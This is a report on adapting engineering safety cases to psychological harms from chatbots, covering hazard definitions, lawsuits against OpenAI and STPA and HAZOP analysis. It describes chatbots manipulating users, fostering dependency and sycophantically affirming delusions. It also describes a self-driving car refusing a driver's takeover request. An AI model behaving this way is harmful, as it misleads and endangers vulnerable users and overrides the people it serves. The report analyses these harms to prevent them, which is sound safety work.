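# Building safety cases for psychological and cognitive harms from AI systems

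## Safety cases, hazard logs and the harms in question

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Engineers write safety cases for systems such as railway signals and chemical plants, where the harm they consider is nearly always bodily, such as a crushed hand or injuries from a collision or explosion. With chatbots, the question is whether the same method can cover damage to a person's mental health, judgement or beliefs. The method uses several everyday words in a narrower sense than usual.

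### Harm, hazard and risk

The usual definitions come from *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) for people who draft safety standards. Harm is injury to people, loss of health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The probability depends on how much people are exposed to the hazard, whether a hazardous event occurs, and how far anyone can avoid or limit the harm. With a circular saw, the spinning blade is the hazard and a severed finger is the harm. The risk depends on how often hands come near the blade, how often one slips, and whether the operator can pull back in time.

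No product is free of risk, so safety is defined by which risks people accept. ISO/IEC define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and a tolerable (or "acceptable") risk as one "accepted in a given context based on the current values of society". Some risk remains after all the controls are in place, and somebody has to decide how much of this residual risk to accept. Measurement can inform that decision but not settle it. ISO/IEC also advise against using "safe" as a descriptive adjective, because people are likely to take it as a promise that there is no risk.

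Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of safety engineering for software-controlled systems, defines a hazard more narrowly, as a state of the system that will lead to a loss if it coincides with the worst surrounding conditions. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies this definition to AI. The definition is useful to designers because it focuses on the system, which they control, rather than its surroundings, which they seldom do. If a chatbot tends to agree with a depressed user's darkest thoughts, that tendency is the hazard and the user's depression is a surrounding condition.

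### Claim, argument and evidence

A safety case consists of a claim about the system, a body of evidence made up of tests, records and analyses, and an argument for why that evidence should persuade a sceptical reader of the claim. European law defines safety assurance only in terms of "planned and systematic actions" that give adequate confidence. In *IEC 61508 Viewpoint on System Safety in the Transport Sector*, Fowler (2022) adds "a compelling argument supported by the body of evidence" to the start of this definition, because he argues that most of the confidence comes from the results of the work and little from the fact that someone did it.

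For the guard on a power press, an invented case might run to three lines:

- Claim: the press will not close on an operator's hand in normal use.
- Argument: a hand can reach the tool only through the gate, and opening the gate stops the press before the hand arrives.
- Evidence: measurements of every gap around the guard, and a test log in which the press stopped at each of 5,000 openings.

A critic could challenge even this short argument. It fails if a tall operator can reach over the gate, and the evidence is weaker if the tests used a new gate but the one in the factory is ten years old. Real safety cases contain many more steps, which engineers often diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). They also keep a hazard log, an up-to-date record of each hazard and what the team is doing about it. The argument and the log depend on each other, because the team can't show that it has controlled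 every hazard if the log is missing some.

### Functional safety and the physical baseline

The switch on the press gate belongs to functional safety, the branch of safety engineering concerned with whether control systems do what is needed for safety. Its best-known general standard is IEC 61508. As Fowler explains it, an assessment under the standard starts from the "equipment under control", something hazardous by nature such as a press, a boiler or the flow of trains along a track. Safety functions are there to reduce its risk to a tolerable level, and the larger the reduction needed, the more dependable they must be.

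Suppose the press would maim someone once a year without its gate, and the tolerable rate is once in 500 years. The gate may then fail at most one in 500 times that someone needs it, a probability of 0.002. IEC 61508 sorts such targets into four safety integrity levels. For functions that operate only rarely, level 1 covers failure probabilities from 0.01 to 0.1 and level 4 those from 0.00001 to 0.0001. The gate's target falls into level 2, which covers 0.001 to 0.01.

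Fowler's main complaint about practice in rail and aviation is that engineers dwell on how often a safety function fails and neglect how much good it does when it works. He writes the actual reduction in risk as

δR(act) = δR(max) − δR(c) − δR(l)

where δR(max) is the reduction that a function free of all failures would achieve, δR(l) is what is lost when the function fails to act, and δR(c) is the new risk that arises when it acts wrongly. The formula carries over to software that talks. Imagine that a chatbot shows a helpline number whenever a user mentions suicide. The message might fail to appear, or it might interrupt a novelist at work on a scene and teach that user to ignore it. It might also appear exactly on time, every time, and change nothing, in which case δR(max) was close to zero from the start and no gain in reliability would help.

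Functional safety is one part of a wider field, system safety, which treats safety as a property of the whole arrangement of machine, people and institutions. Dobbe draws on Leveson's point that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety, and illustrates the wider view with the fatal crash of a Tesla near Williston, Florida, in May 2016. The car's automated system could not identify a truck crossing its path. The US National Transportation Safety Board also found that the design let the driver rely too much on the automation and disengage from driving for long periods. Safety engineers therefore already worried about over-reliance, but they counted it as a cause of the crash, and the harm was the driver's death.

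That order of priorities has a history. Fowler traces IEC 61508 to the process industries, and the subcommittee in charge of it still belongs to the IEC's committee on industrial-process measurement, control and automation. Electropedia, the IEC's online dictionary, follows an earlier edition of the ISO/IEC guide, from 1999, and its entry *harm* (2013) begins with "physical injury or damage to the health of people". *IEC61508 Guide*, an introduction to the standard, uses the same words in its definition of safety. ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard derived from IEC 61508, defines harm in nearly the same way, judging by the glossary *ISO 26262 용어*.

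*Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues, 2025) gives several reasons why the physical focus lasted. Nearly everyone agrees that bodily injury is bad, so regulators can address it without taking a political side. Injuries are also visible and fairly easy to count. The field spread through the nuclear and aviation industries from the 1950s to the 1980s, when systems followed fixed rules within a single domain and could do little harm beyond physical injury. When engineers did study the mind, they mostly did so to prevent physical harm, for example by examining how a crowded display slows a pilot's reactions.

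The 2014 guide's definition of harm no longer includes the word "physical", and Outsourced Pharma (2021) called a similar change in ISO 14971, the risk standard for medical devices, subtle but very important. Arguably, "damage to the health of people" always covered mental illness. The phrase fits a delusion that puts someone in hospital well enough, but it is a much less natural description of a decision that a machine covertly steered or a friendship that lapsed, and people dispute whether "safety" should cover such cases.

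### Manipulation, dependency and distorted belief

Manipulation is influence that works by bypassing or weakening a person's reasoning. For example, Arizona alleged in an October 2026 lawsuit that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information with it and sometimes discourages them from telling parents, authorities or friends, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). If that is right, teenagers are choosing whom to confide in under pressure they may not notice.

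Dependency occurs when a person finds it hard to reduce their reliance on the system, and that reliance displaces other sources of support or skill. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) collects 18 reported cases of severe harm after chatbot use. In one, a 35-year-old man became attached to a chatbot. When the service changed, he fell into delusional grief and became aggressive towards his family and the police.

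A distorted belief is a false belief that the system creates or strengthens, up to and including delusion. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues cite reports that people with managed schizophrenia relapsed after chatbots told them their diagnoses were wrong.

The researchers write that chatbots "demonstrably contributed" to the outcome in all 18 cases, but a collection like this can't establish that. They picked three cases for each of six conditions, all with bad outcomes, and made no comparison with similar people who never used a chatbot or who used one and were fine. The cases are good evidence of how harm can occur, which makes them useful for identifying hazards, but they don't show how often it occurs or how ill each person would have become without a chatbot.

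Lawsuits need still more care, because a complaint contains only one side's account. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that they filed eight separate suits in eight state courts, but coordinated them and used the same counsel. The states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims about products that were harmful. They say that ChatGPT has encouraged delusions, given dangerous medical advice and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They also cite some models' sycophancy (their habit of flattering and agreeing) and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI set out to manipulate users and build dependency. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan) notes that Arizona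 makes a separate claim of deception by omission, alleging that OpenAI hid its use of such "dark patterns". The states want civil penalties, deletion of data and injunctions that could halt advanced AI testing until OpenAI puts specific safeguards in place.

OpenAI responds that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. Fortune reports that all the incidents in the complaints may predate August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a version for teenagers. The states reply that the current version may be no less dangerous. No ruling in any of the eight suits was known by early December 2026, so the claims remain allegations.

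Other states have also sued OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General's Office announced the earliest of these suits in June, in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. OpenAI has fought to keep that case away from a state jury, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*. Texas sued on 23 October, calling ChatGPT addictive to children, as Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* reports. California sued in November over safety claims that its attorney general considers deceptive, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). Much of this litigation concerns whether OpenAI can support its claims that its product is safe, and a safety case is meant to provide that support.

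### Why a conversation is harder than a guard

An inspector can open the gate of the press and see whether the machine stops. The result doesn't depend on what the operator believes about the press. Human behaviour still matters, and ISO/IEC concede that even well-designed guards "can fail or be violated", but an inspector can photograph a guard that someone has wedged open.

Harm from a chatbot depends on the user's own judgement. A false sentence does damage only if the reader believes it, acts on it or comes back for more, and words that comfort one person may confirm another's delusion. This particularly affects one ingredient of risk, the possibility of avoiding or limiting harm. That possibility normally counts in the operator's favour, because people can see a blade and pull away. But a user whose trust in a chatbot has grown for weeks may not notice the danger, because the hazard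 has weakened the judgement needed to recognise it. IEC 61508 gives limited help here because, according to a note Fowler quotes from the standard, it does not consider human-factor requirements in detail.

The harm also builds up. In the cases that Archiwaranguprok and colleagues discuss, one chatbot went along with a user's ideas of homicide across more than 5,000 messages, and others reinforced psychotic beliefs over weeks. A guard fails on a particular demand, so engineers can count demands and failures. In a long conversation, each reply might pass inspection even though the conversation as a whole does harm. This can happen without any malfunction, because users like warmth, agreement and a good memory, and developers build them in on purpose. The older method has least to offer for these slow harms. Some harms are sudden, and a reply that gives a suicidal person a method looks much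 more like a failed guard.

### The example chatbot

A fictional product can illustrate each step of the work. It is a general-purpose chatbot with 10 million weekly users, who ask it for help with homework, emails, recipes, money and personal problems. Its developer did not design it as a companion or a therapist. It has memory across sessions, so something a user mentioned in March can shape an answer in June. With this many users, even a harm that affects one user in 100,000 in a given week affects 100 people that week.

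The developer's safety team tracks three hazards:

- H1: the chatbot steers a user's decision by covert means.
- H2: the chatbot encourages reliance that displaces human contact.
- H3: the chatbot repeatedly affirms a false belief.

Each hazard is a behaviour of the system, and the harm is what may follow from it. Under H1, the chatbot might answer a user who is considering cancelling a paid subscription by leaving out the cheapest option and playing on a fear of missing out that the user once confessed. Under H2, it might tell a widower who talks to it every night that it will always be there for him, and never mention the sister he used to ring on Sundays. Under H3, it might agree with a user who suspects the neighbours of sending coded signals, then treat the signals as fact in later sessions because its memory stored them that way. One hazard can also make another worse. Someone who has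 stopped seeing friends, for example, has lost the people most likely to question a suspicion about the neighbours.

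## Deciding which psychological harms the case covers

A team building a safety case has to define harm before it starts looking for hazards, because the definition determines which hazards it looks for. Suppose the example chatbot leaves a student in tears over a blunt comment on an essay, leaves a widower content but alone, and nudges a million voters slightly towards one party. A team that counts only diagnosable illness may record none of these effects, while one that counts every bad effect on society has to record them all, along with many others it can't test for.

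### Psychological harm in, systemic harm out

Fearnley and colleagues want safety engineers to address psychological harm but not systemic harm, meaning broad damage to communities or institutions, such as racial bias in access to healthcare or the erosion of democratic norms. They don't treat systemic harm as less serious, but they assign it to the larger field of "ethical AI", which includes safety. A system could therefore be safe in their sense and still be unacceptable.

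Their main reason is that a risk assessor can't tell from a model's outputs how much one product contributes to systemic harms, which build up over years and depend on politics, culture and the economy. They also worry about overload, and quote the technology journalist Reed Albergotti, who compares the trend to asking the US workplace safety agency to prevent discrimination as well as injuries.

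They argue that psychological harm is close enough to existing practice to fit in a safety case. Psychologists have questionnaires for measuring distress, health services collect data on mental illness, and a standard tool such as the bow-tie diagram can map the causes and effects of a chatbot's abusive reply. Their precedent is social media, where worries about depression, disordered eating and self-harm among young users led legislators in several countries to write new rules. Much of the research they cite on social media reports associations, which don't establish causation, so the precedent is better evidence that legislators will act on psychological harm than of how much harm the platforms cause.

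The person harmed need not be the user. For example, Dora is an automated assistant that holds telephone consultations with patients in Britain's National Health Service. If Dora takes all the easy cases, clinicians see only the hard ones and may burn out sooner.

The practical argument would also count against covering dependency, which builds up slowly and has outside causes such as bereavement or losing a job. But dependency happens to a particular person, whom a researcher can interview, follow over time and compare with similar people. Whether a harm can be studied in this way seems a better criterion than speed or directness. In the example of the million voters, the safety case would then cover the covert steering of any one voter but not the effect on the election.

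### How bad the harm has to be

Fearnley and colleagues count any emotional or mental suffering or distress as psychological harm, from passing frustration, sadness or anger up to new or worsened mental illness. They reject a higher threshold, such as requiring a diagnosis, because it would not reflect what users experience.

They argue that a low threshold for harm would not make almost every product unsafe, because a system is unsafe only if it poses an unacceptable risk of harm. If the example chatbot spoils the evening of one user in 1,000 each week, it harms 10,000 people a week but may still be acceptably safe. The argument is sound, but whoever rates the risks and decides which to accept must then deal with all the trivial cases that a high threshold would have filtered out at the start.

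A diagnosis is useful as a threshold because clinicians work from published criteria, a second clinician can check the first, and a developer can't dismiss a hospital admission as subjective. But some harms appear long before a diagnosis, and others never lead to one. Someone may withdraw from friends for months before meeting the criteria for depression, and a user whom the chatbot steered into a bad decision may never meet the criteria for any disorder. A team that waited for diagnoses would learn about H3 (affirming false beliefs) mostly from its worst cases, and almost nothing about H1 (covert steering).

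A test based on distress also misses some harms, and lowering the threshold further wouldn't capture them. The student who cries over the essay is distressed, but the widower looks forward to his nightly conversation, and a user may feel relieved when the chatbot agrees about the neighbours.

Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2026), in *Affective AI Safety*, propose a wider category that would cover such people. They define an affective harm as an effect on someone's emotional life that reduces their wellbeing, emotional autonomy, control over their feelings or ability to act as themselves, "whether or not recognized as harmful by the individual". One type is relational harm, which can affect a user's friends and relatives even if they have never used the system. Another is bias, as when a model attributes sadness to women and anger to men in identical scenarios. The most unusual is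 "self-alienation", in which a person's feelings gradually come to reflect the system's influence more than the person's history and values.

This definition covers the widower, but it is hard to test. If people can suffer harm and sincerely deny it, someone else has to be able to demonstrate it, and Ifländer and colleagues concede that the necessary benchmarks and metrics don't yet exist. Self-alienation is the hardest harm to demonstrate. The chatbot may have changed what the widower wants from company, or he may simply have changed his mind, and they offer no measurement that would distinguish the two. Their definition of an unsafe system also leaves out acceptable risk. It classifies a system as unsafe if it influences emotions and this causes harm in normal use. Read literally, that would make nearly any chatbot with 10 million users unsafe.

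A workable compromise is to count distress, and also setbacks that someone else could observe, such as a steady fall in contact with friends, even if the user doesn't mind them. A diagnosis then indicates how severe a harm is, but is no longer required for the harm to count.

### The cost of a wider definition

Words for harm tend to broaden in meaning over time, which the psychologist Nick Haslam named "concept creep" in 2016. One of his examples is bullying, which in the 1970s meant repeated, intentional aggression by a child against a weaker one. The word then expanded vertically to include milder acts, such as one-off or unintended ones, and horizontally to include new kinds of behaviour, such as shunning a colleague at work or intimidating someone online.

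In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) find that the meaning of "safety" in AI has crept horizontally to include systemic injustice and human extinction, and vertically from severe psychological injury, such as trauma, down to everyday wellbeing. They decline to say whether this expansion is progress, although both also worked on *Risk of What?*, whose distress threshold is a clear case of vertical creep.

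Fearnley and Habli list benefits and drawbacks of a broader concept of safety. It encourages assessors to look at how risks combine. It can also improve safety cases, because developers have to state which harms they considered, why those harms matter for their system, and for whom the remaining risk is acceptable. However, researchers disagree about what belongs in the field, and if everything is a safety issue, the term gives no guidance. Fearnley and Habli also warn of "safetywashing", or passing off general improvements in a model as progress on safety. For instance, the developer of the example chatbot might present a reduction in factual errors as a safety improvement, even though the new version still agrees with anyone who suspects their neighbours.

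Whether a wide scope helps or hurts therefore depends on how specific the author is. Published lists of harms can help the author be specific. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) groups 69 specific harms into nine types, drawing on a repository of more than 1,500 incidents and issues. The psychological harms include addiction, isolation, manipulation, over-reliance and radicalisation. The taxonomy is useful as a checklist, but its definitions are too loose to test against. For example, it defines addiction as dependence on a technology, and over-reliance as an obsessive belief in a system's accuracy that results in, among other things, addiction.

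How they refined their list is more useful to a safety team. Members of the working group labelled 39 real incidents over nine rounds, measured their agreement, and adjusted definitions where they disagreed. The chatbot's team could do the same with 50 of the chatbot's conversations. If two trained reviewers can't agree on which conversations contain manipulation, the definition isn't ready to use in a claim.

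### Making each harm testable

For manipulation, the author has to say whether the harm lies in the method, the result or both. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes manipulation from rational persuasion, which gives people relevant facts and sound reasons and leaves them room to reflect. Manipulation, which may exploit a bias or misrepresent information, always does process harm because it fails to respect the person's ability to decide. It does outcome harm only if it changes a belief or an action in a way that goes against the person's interests.

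A user might ask a chatbot about cancelling a subscription and not be told about the cheapest option. If she cancels anyway, the chatbot has caused only process harm. If she stays and pays for a year of something she doesn't use, it has also caused outcome harm.

Process harm and outcome harm need separate tests. For process harm, reviewers can count manipulative cues in transcripts, such as false urgency or a missing option. One rule of thumb is to ask whether the reply would still work if the chatbot explained what it was doing. For outcome harm, the team can compare people's decisions with those of similar people who received a plain answer, then ask whether the difference left them worse off. Akbulut and colleagues use changes in belief and behaviour as a proxy for harm, partly because causing real harm in an experiment would be unethical. They note that this measure also includes the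 effects of honest persuasion.

A team can normally argue that a hazard rarely leads to harm. If the case counts process harm, the manipulative reply is itself the harm, so the team cannot defend it by showing that bad outcomes are rare. Process harm is still worth counting because a team can observe the chatbot's replies before release, when there are no outcomes yet. But the team should count manipulative replies and bad outcomes separately, since Akbulut and colleagues found in experiments that frequent manipulative cues did not consistently predict successful manipulation.

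Hours of use are a poor measure of dependency, although the developer already has the data. A translator may work with the chatbot for six hours a day and not miss it during a fortnight's holiday, while the widower may use it for 40 minutes a night and be unable to skip a night. Ifländer and colleagues distinguish research on engagement, which asks how a system affects people's behaviour, from their own concern with how it affects the person. The World Health Organization similarly defines gaming disorder by loss of control and damage to the rest of a person's life, not by hours played.

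Each half of the definition of dependency therefore needs its own test. The team could ask volunteers to halve their use for two weeks to see whether they struggle to cut down. It could also track how often users see friends, or how well they write unaided, to see whether the chatbot displaces anything. Neither result alone would establish dependency, because many people would struggle to give up their glasses, and someone who stops ringing a taxi firm because an app is quicker has lost little. Lonely people may also turn to a chatbot because they are lonely, so a single survey showing that heavy users have fewer friends can't separate cause from effect. The team needs to follow the same people over time and compare them with similar people who don't use the chatbot.

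Distorted belief raises the awkward question of who decides whether a belief is false. Checking only whether each of the chatbot's sentences is true would miss part of the problem. Ifländer and colleagues cite a formal result by Chandra and colleagues (2026) that even a perfectly rational user can spiral into delusion when a chatbot is sycophantic, and that removing its fabrications doesn't prevent this. A chatbot can presumably mislead someone through agreement and selective emphasis without making a false statement.

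A developer shouldn't appoint itself the judge of truth in general, and mostly it doesn't need to. It can sort beliefs by who is in a position to settle them:

| Kind of belief | Example | Who decides | What the team tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open to public checking | A user can safely stop taking lithium overnight | A reference named in advance, such as national clinical guidance | Whether the chatbot affirms the error |
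| Private | The neighbours are sending coded signals | Nobody at the developer can | Whether the chatbot sounds surer than its evidence allows |
| Contested | A particular war was just | Nobody, so the belief itself is out of scope | Whether the chatbot misstates the evidence or hides the disagreement |

The private cases matter most for H3. In these cases, the team judges the chatbot's conduct, not the user's belief. The chatbot has heard only the user's side of the story, so treating the signals as fact is a failure even if the user is right about the neighbours.

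A belief should count as contested only if informed people disagree about it after looking at the evidence. Otherwise, any sufficiently loud group could take a medical falsehood out of scope. Borderline cases will cause arguments, so a small panel from outside the developer, including a clinician, could rule on them and record its reasons. If the panel splits, the team treats the belief as contested and still tests whether the chatbot describes the dispute fairly.

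### What the law counts

Legislators have faced the same choice and have not settled on one answer. Fearnley and colleagues report that section 234 of the UK's Online Safety Act 2023 defines harm as "physical or psychological". The Act sets a higher bar for the offence of sending a knowingly false message, which requires the sender to intend "non-trivial" harm.

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act sets a much higher threshold, because it bans practices outright. Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, guidance from the German regulator, lists three conditions that must all hold: the system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques; their objective or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour; and this causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, "significant harm". Under the European Commission's guidelines, that phrase covers psychological and financial harm as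 well as physical harm, according to EPR, a network of services for people with disabilities.

A scope statement should use the wording of the enacted law. Both *Risk of What?* and *Concept Creep* quote the 2021 proposal, which referred to "physical or psychological harm". The final text removed "physical or psychological" and added "significant", so it covers more kinds of harm, but only when the harm is significant.

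The Article's purpose also doesn't match its test. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes the goal as protecting people's ability to make autonomous decisions, which concerns process, but the ban depends on outcomes, as Akbulut and colleagues point out. A chatbot that tries to manipulate every user but is unlikely to do any of them significant harm falls outside the ban.

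The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) has the most clinical definition. It counts "medically recognised damage to psychological health" as personal injury, and people can claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was at fault. A recital in the explanatory preamble adds that the damage should be medically certified, affect the victim's general state of health and be of a kind that could require therapy or treatment. The new rules cover products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*.

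Software counts as a product under the directive, and the preamble names AI systems. The preamble also excludes information, such as the content of an e-book. Lawyers could dispute whether a chatbot's reply is more like software or information, and the answer may determine whether the directive covers H3.

These thresholds suit their purposes. A court that awards compensation needs proof that an injury happened, whereas a safety case is meant to prevent the injury, so its author has good reason to set a lower threshold than the directive does. A safety case can usefully borrow another of the directive's rules, which requires courts to consider "reasonably foreseeable use" when they decide whether a product is defective. The developer of the example chatbot can easily foresee that some people will use it as a companion.

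### A scope statement for the example chatbot

A statement for the fictional product might read as follows:

- System: the current version of the chatbot, with memory across sessions switched on.
- Users: everyone aged 13 or over, including people who are bereaved, isolated or mentally ill, whether or not the developer knows it.
- Uses: homework, emails, recipes, money and personal problems, together with foreseeable uses outside the design, such as nightly companionship, support in a crisis and requests to confirm a suspicion.
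- Time span: the first 12 months of a person's use, plus three months after the person stops or the developer changes the service.
- Harm from H1: covert steering of a decision, with a separate count of the decisions that left users worse off.
- Harm from H2: reliance that a user finds hard to reduce and that displaces human contact or a skill.
- Harm from H3: a publicly checkable error that the chatbot strengthens, or a private belief that it affirms beyond its evidence.
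- Threshold: distress that outlasts the conversation, or a setback that someone else could observe even if the user doesn't mind it. Self-harm and violence that follow from H1, H2 or H3 count too.
- Exclusions: effects on elections, public debate or whole social groups; the truth of contested beliefs; strain on relatives who don't use the chatbot; instructions for weapons; and children under 13.

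Each exclusion should come with a reason and the name of whoever handles the matter instead. Weapons instructions, for instance, belong in a separate case with different experts. The team leaves out strain on relatives because it cannot contact them to gather evidence, not because it considers them unimportant. It also sets the threshold above irritation that passes within a conversation, to keep the hazard log readable, although Fearnley and colleagues would count such irritation.

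Some of the case's boundaries depend on how well the team can enforce them. Suppose the case excludes children, but one in 200 of the chatbot's 10 million users is a child who gave a false age. The case would not cover those 50,000 users, so the team needs evidence of how well its age checks work before it can rely on that boundary.

The time span is the most arbitrary choice. Covering the three months after a change to the service should catch the kind of grief some users have felt when a familiar chatbot changed. Twelve months of use is long enough for memory to accumulate and short enough for a study to finish before the product changes too much, but there is no evidence that it is better than other periods. Under the directive, a manufacturer's liability normally expires after 10 years, or 25 if an injury's symptoms are slow to emerge, so a reviewer could fairly ask what the team expects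 to happen to the widower in his third year.

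## Finding the hazards

Hazard analysis identifies how the chatbot might cause the harms covered by the scope statement. H1, H2 and H3 are a start, but they lack detail. An engineer who reads "The chatbot repeatedly affirms a false belief" can't tell whether to change the memory, the training or the wording of a reply. There may also be a fourth hazard that nobody has thought of.

Engineers can look for physical hazards using methods that have been in use for decades. Menon and Rainer (2025) point out in *Identifying Ethical Hazards in Safety-Critical Systems* that no such method exists for ethical hazards, which include deception and over-attachment, so the result depends mainly on how good the team is. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), it is also unclear which hazardous events developers should look for in the most advanced AI systems. Researchers have mostly responded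 by adapting older methods.

### Working back from a loss with STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which grew out of Leveson's work, treats accidents as failures of control, in which a person, program or organisation doesn't keep a process within safe limits. These failures can happen even when every component works. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) notes that analysts have recently begun to apply STPA to frontier AI systems. The analysis starts from a loss, which can be the loss of anything a stakeholder values, so it need not be bodily.

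Sirgabsou, Hardin and colleagues (2024), in *AV-PsySafe*, adapt STPA to the state of mind of a person in a self-driving car. In their invented scenario, a driver is trying such a car for the first time when another vehicle merges onto the motorway. The car moves left to make room, but a braking fault makes it swerve from side to side. The driver asks to take over. The car refuses, shows a vague message about a malfunction, and swerves again as it returns to its lane. There is no collision, so an analysis of physical harm alone could miss what the driver went through. The psychological version has four steps:

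1. **Losses and hazards.** The analysts draw a boundary around the driver and the car, leaving the road and other traffic outside. They list the losses to prevent: loss of trust in the car; stress, shock or trauma; and fear of death, injury or damage. Then they list hazards that could lead to these losses, such as a sudden manoeuvre without warning or an ignored request to take over, and write a goal to prevent each one.
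2. **Control structure.** They draw the driver at the top, the automated driving system in the middle and the vehicle at the bottom. Commands run down the diagram and feedback runs up. The driver's part includes what the driver perceives, understands and expects, and also the driver's beliefs and psychological state. A vague warning can therefore produce a false belief, which leads to both fear and a bad decision.
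3. **Unsafe control actions.** For each command or message, they ask what would happen if the controller failed to provide it, provided it when that was unsafe, got the timing or order wrong, or stopped too soon or went on too long. In the scenario, the car fails to explain the fault clearly and fails to respond to the driver's request.
4. **Loss scenarios.** They work out why each unsafe action might occur. The message may be vague because the brakes sent incomplete data. The car may have refused to hand over because it calculated that the driver had too little time to take control.

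In that last case, the refusal that frightened the driver may have been the physically safer choice. Sirgabsou and colleagues derive a requirement that the car respect human agency. They acknowledge that this requirement could conflict with physical safety and leave the trade-off to later work.

They present the scenario as an illustration and don't claim to have validated the method. It suits immediate reactions better than slow ones. It also assumes a person in an average psychological state, with no more than moderate anxiety and no earlier trauma from such cars. They advise developers to work with psychologists on groups who may react differently. A chatbot team can't start from the average user, because its scope statement deliberately includes people who are bereaved, isolated or mentally ill.

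The list of losses also needs changing. Sirgabsou and colleagues count lost trust as a loss because they want people to accept self-driving cars. But a driver who trusts a car less after it swerves has learned something true about it. A chatbot team that copied this item would count the scepticism that protects users from H3 as a harm.

### The neighbours' signals: STPA on H3

Suppose a user of the example chatbot suspects that the neighbours are sending coded signals. The loss is that he becomes more certain without good reason and suffers as a result, perhaps through fear, a quarrel or a hospital admission. The goal is that the chatbot never expresses more confidence in the suspicion than the evidence supports, in one session or across many.

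The user belongs at the top of the control structure. He controls the conversation by choosing what to say, and his own life by deciding whether to confront the neighbours, ring a friend or see a doctor. He bases these decisions on his beliefs about the world, known in STPA as a process model, which he updates from what he sees in the street, what other people tell him and what the chatbot replies. The chatbot, below him, is also a controller. It can agree, ask a question, offer another explanation or save a note to memory, and its process model comes from his messages and its stored notes.

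One pass through the loop might go like this. He writes that the porch light opposite flashed twice as he came home. The chatbot replies that this does sound deliberate, and saves a note that the neighbours signal to him. Two days later he mentions "the signals" in passing, and the chatbot retrieves the note and answers as if the matter were settled. He takes this as confirmation from a second source, but all the chatbot's information about the neighbours came from him, and he has grown more certain without seeing anything new.

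Under H3, damage to the user's process model is itself the harm, whereas in most uses of STPA a wrong process model causes some other harm, such as a crash when a pilot misjudges the plane's height. The team therefore can't list "the user can correct the chatbot" as a safeguard without further justification.

The developer is a third controller, above both of them, and the feedback it receives may be just as misleading. A user who feels believed is likely to rate the reply highly and come back the next day, so satisfaction scores could rise as the harm gets worse.

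Which part of a system controls another can also change. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applied STPA to three AI systems and found that the same component could be controlled in one setting and be the controller in another. A hospital alert is advice if doctors may ignore it, but it effectively directs them if the hospital requires them to follow it. A chatbot can gain control without any change of rules, as the user comes to rely on it. The team could draw the diagram twice, once for the user's first week and once for the sixth month, with the chatbot placed above the user as the controller in the second version.

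Each of the four STPA categories then suggests at least one unsafe control action:

| Category | Unsafe control action under H3 |
|---|---|
| Not provided | The chatbot offers no ordinary explanation when the user describes the signals for the third session running |
| Provided when unsafe | The chatbot says the flashes sound deliberate, although it has only the user's account |
| Wrong time or order | The chatbot saves the suspicion as a fact before asking what else could explain it |
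| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The chatbot suggests a faulty light sensor, then drops the idea for good at the user's first objection |

The last step is to ask why each of these might happen. The chatbot may save the suspicion as a fact because the software that condenses its notes shortened "the user thinks the neighbours are signalling" to "the neighbours are signalling". A memory that records who said what would fix this. The chatbot may call the flashes deliberate because its training rewarded agreement, which no change to the memory would fix. It may miss how serious the situation has become because it has no information that he has stopped going to work, in which case it needs to ask about his daily life.

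STPA fits H3 less well in one respect, because its four categories apply to single actions. The chatbot may do harm by agreeing for the tenth time that a flashing light is odd, though agreeing once does none. Each entry therefore has to include some history, such as "for the third session running". Rismani and colleagues similarly found that whether an action was unsafe often depended more on its social context than on technical timing. They also concede that a diagram of control and feedback captures social influence and shared decisions poorly. This is a bigger problem for H2, because a widower's fondness for the chatbot may grow over months without any single reply that an analyst would mark as an unsafe command.

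### Guide words and the user's expectations

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) starts from what the system does. A group applies guide words to each function in turn. In a chemical plant, for example, applying "more" to pressure prompts the group to ask what would happen if the pressure rose too high.

*EHAZOP* (Menon, Rainer and colleagues, 2024) adapts the method to the ethical hazards of robots that help people at home. Its seven guide words are "more", "less", "early", "late", "opposite", "in addition" and "never". Participants apply them to the robot's functions, sometimes together with its appearance or degree of autonomy, to produce questions such as "What if the robot did this with less autonomy than the user expects?"

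As the question shows, participants judge each deviation by what the user expects. A robot or chatbot can work exactly as its designers intended and still do more than its user expected.

The trial used Ari, a humanoid robot with a touchscreen. Five participants had time to analyse two functions and the robot's physical design, and they recorded 21 applications of ethical hazards. Two of the hazards, which they named "erosion of confidence" and "lack of associative control", did not appear in BS 8611, a British standard on the ethics of robots.

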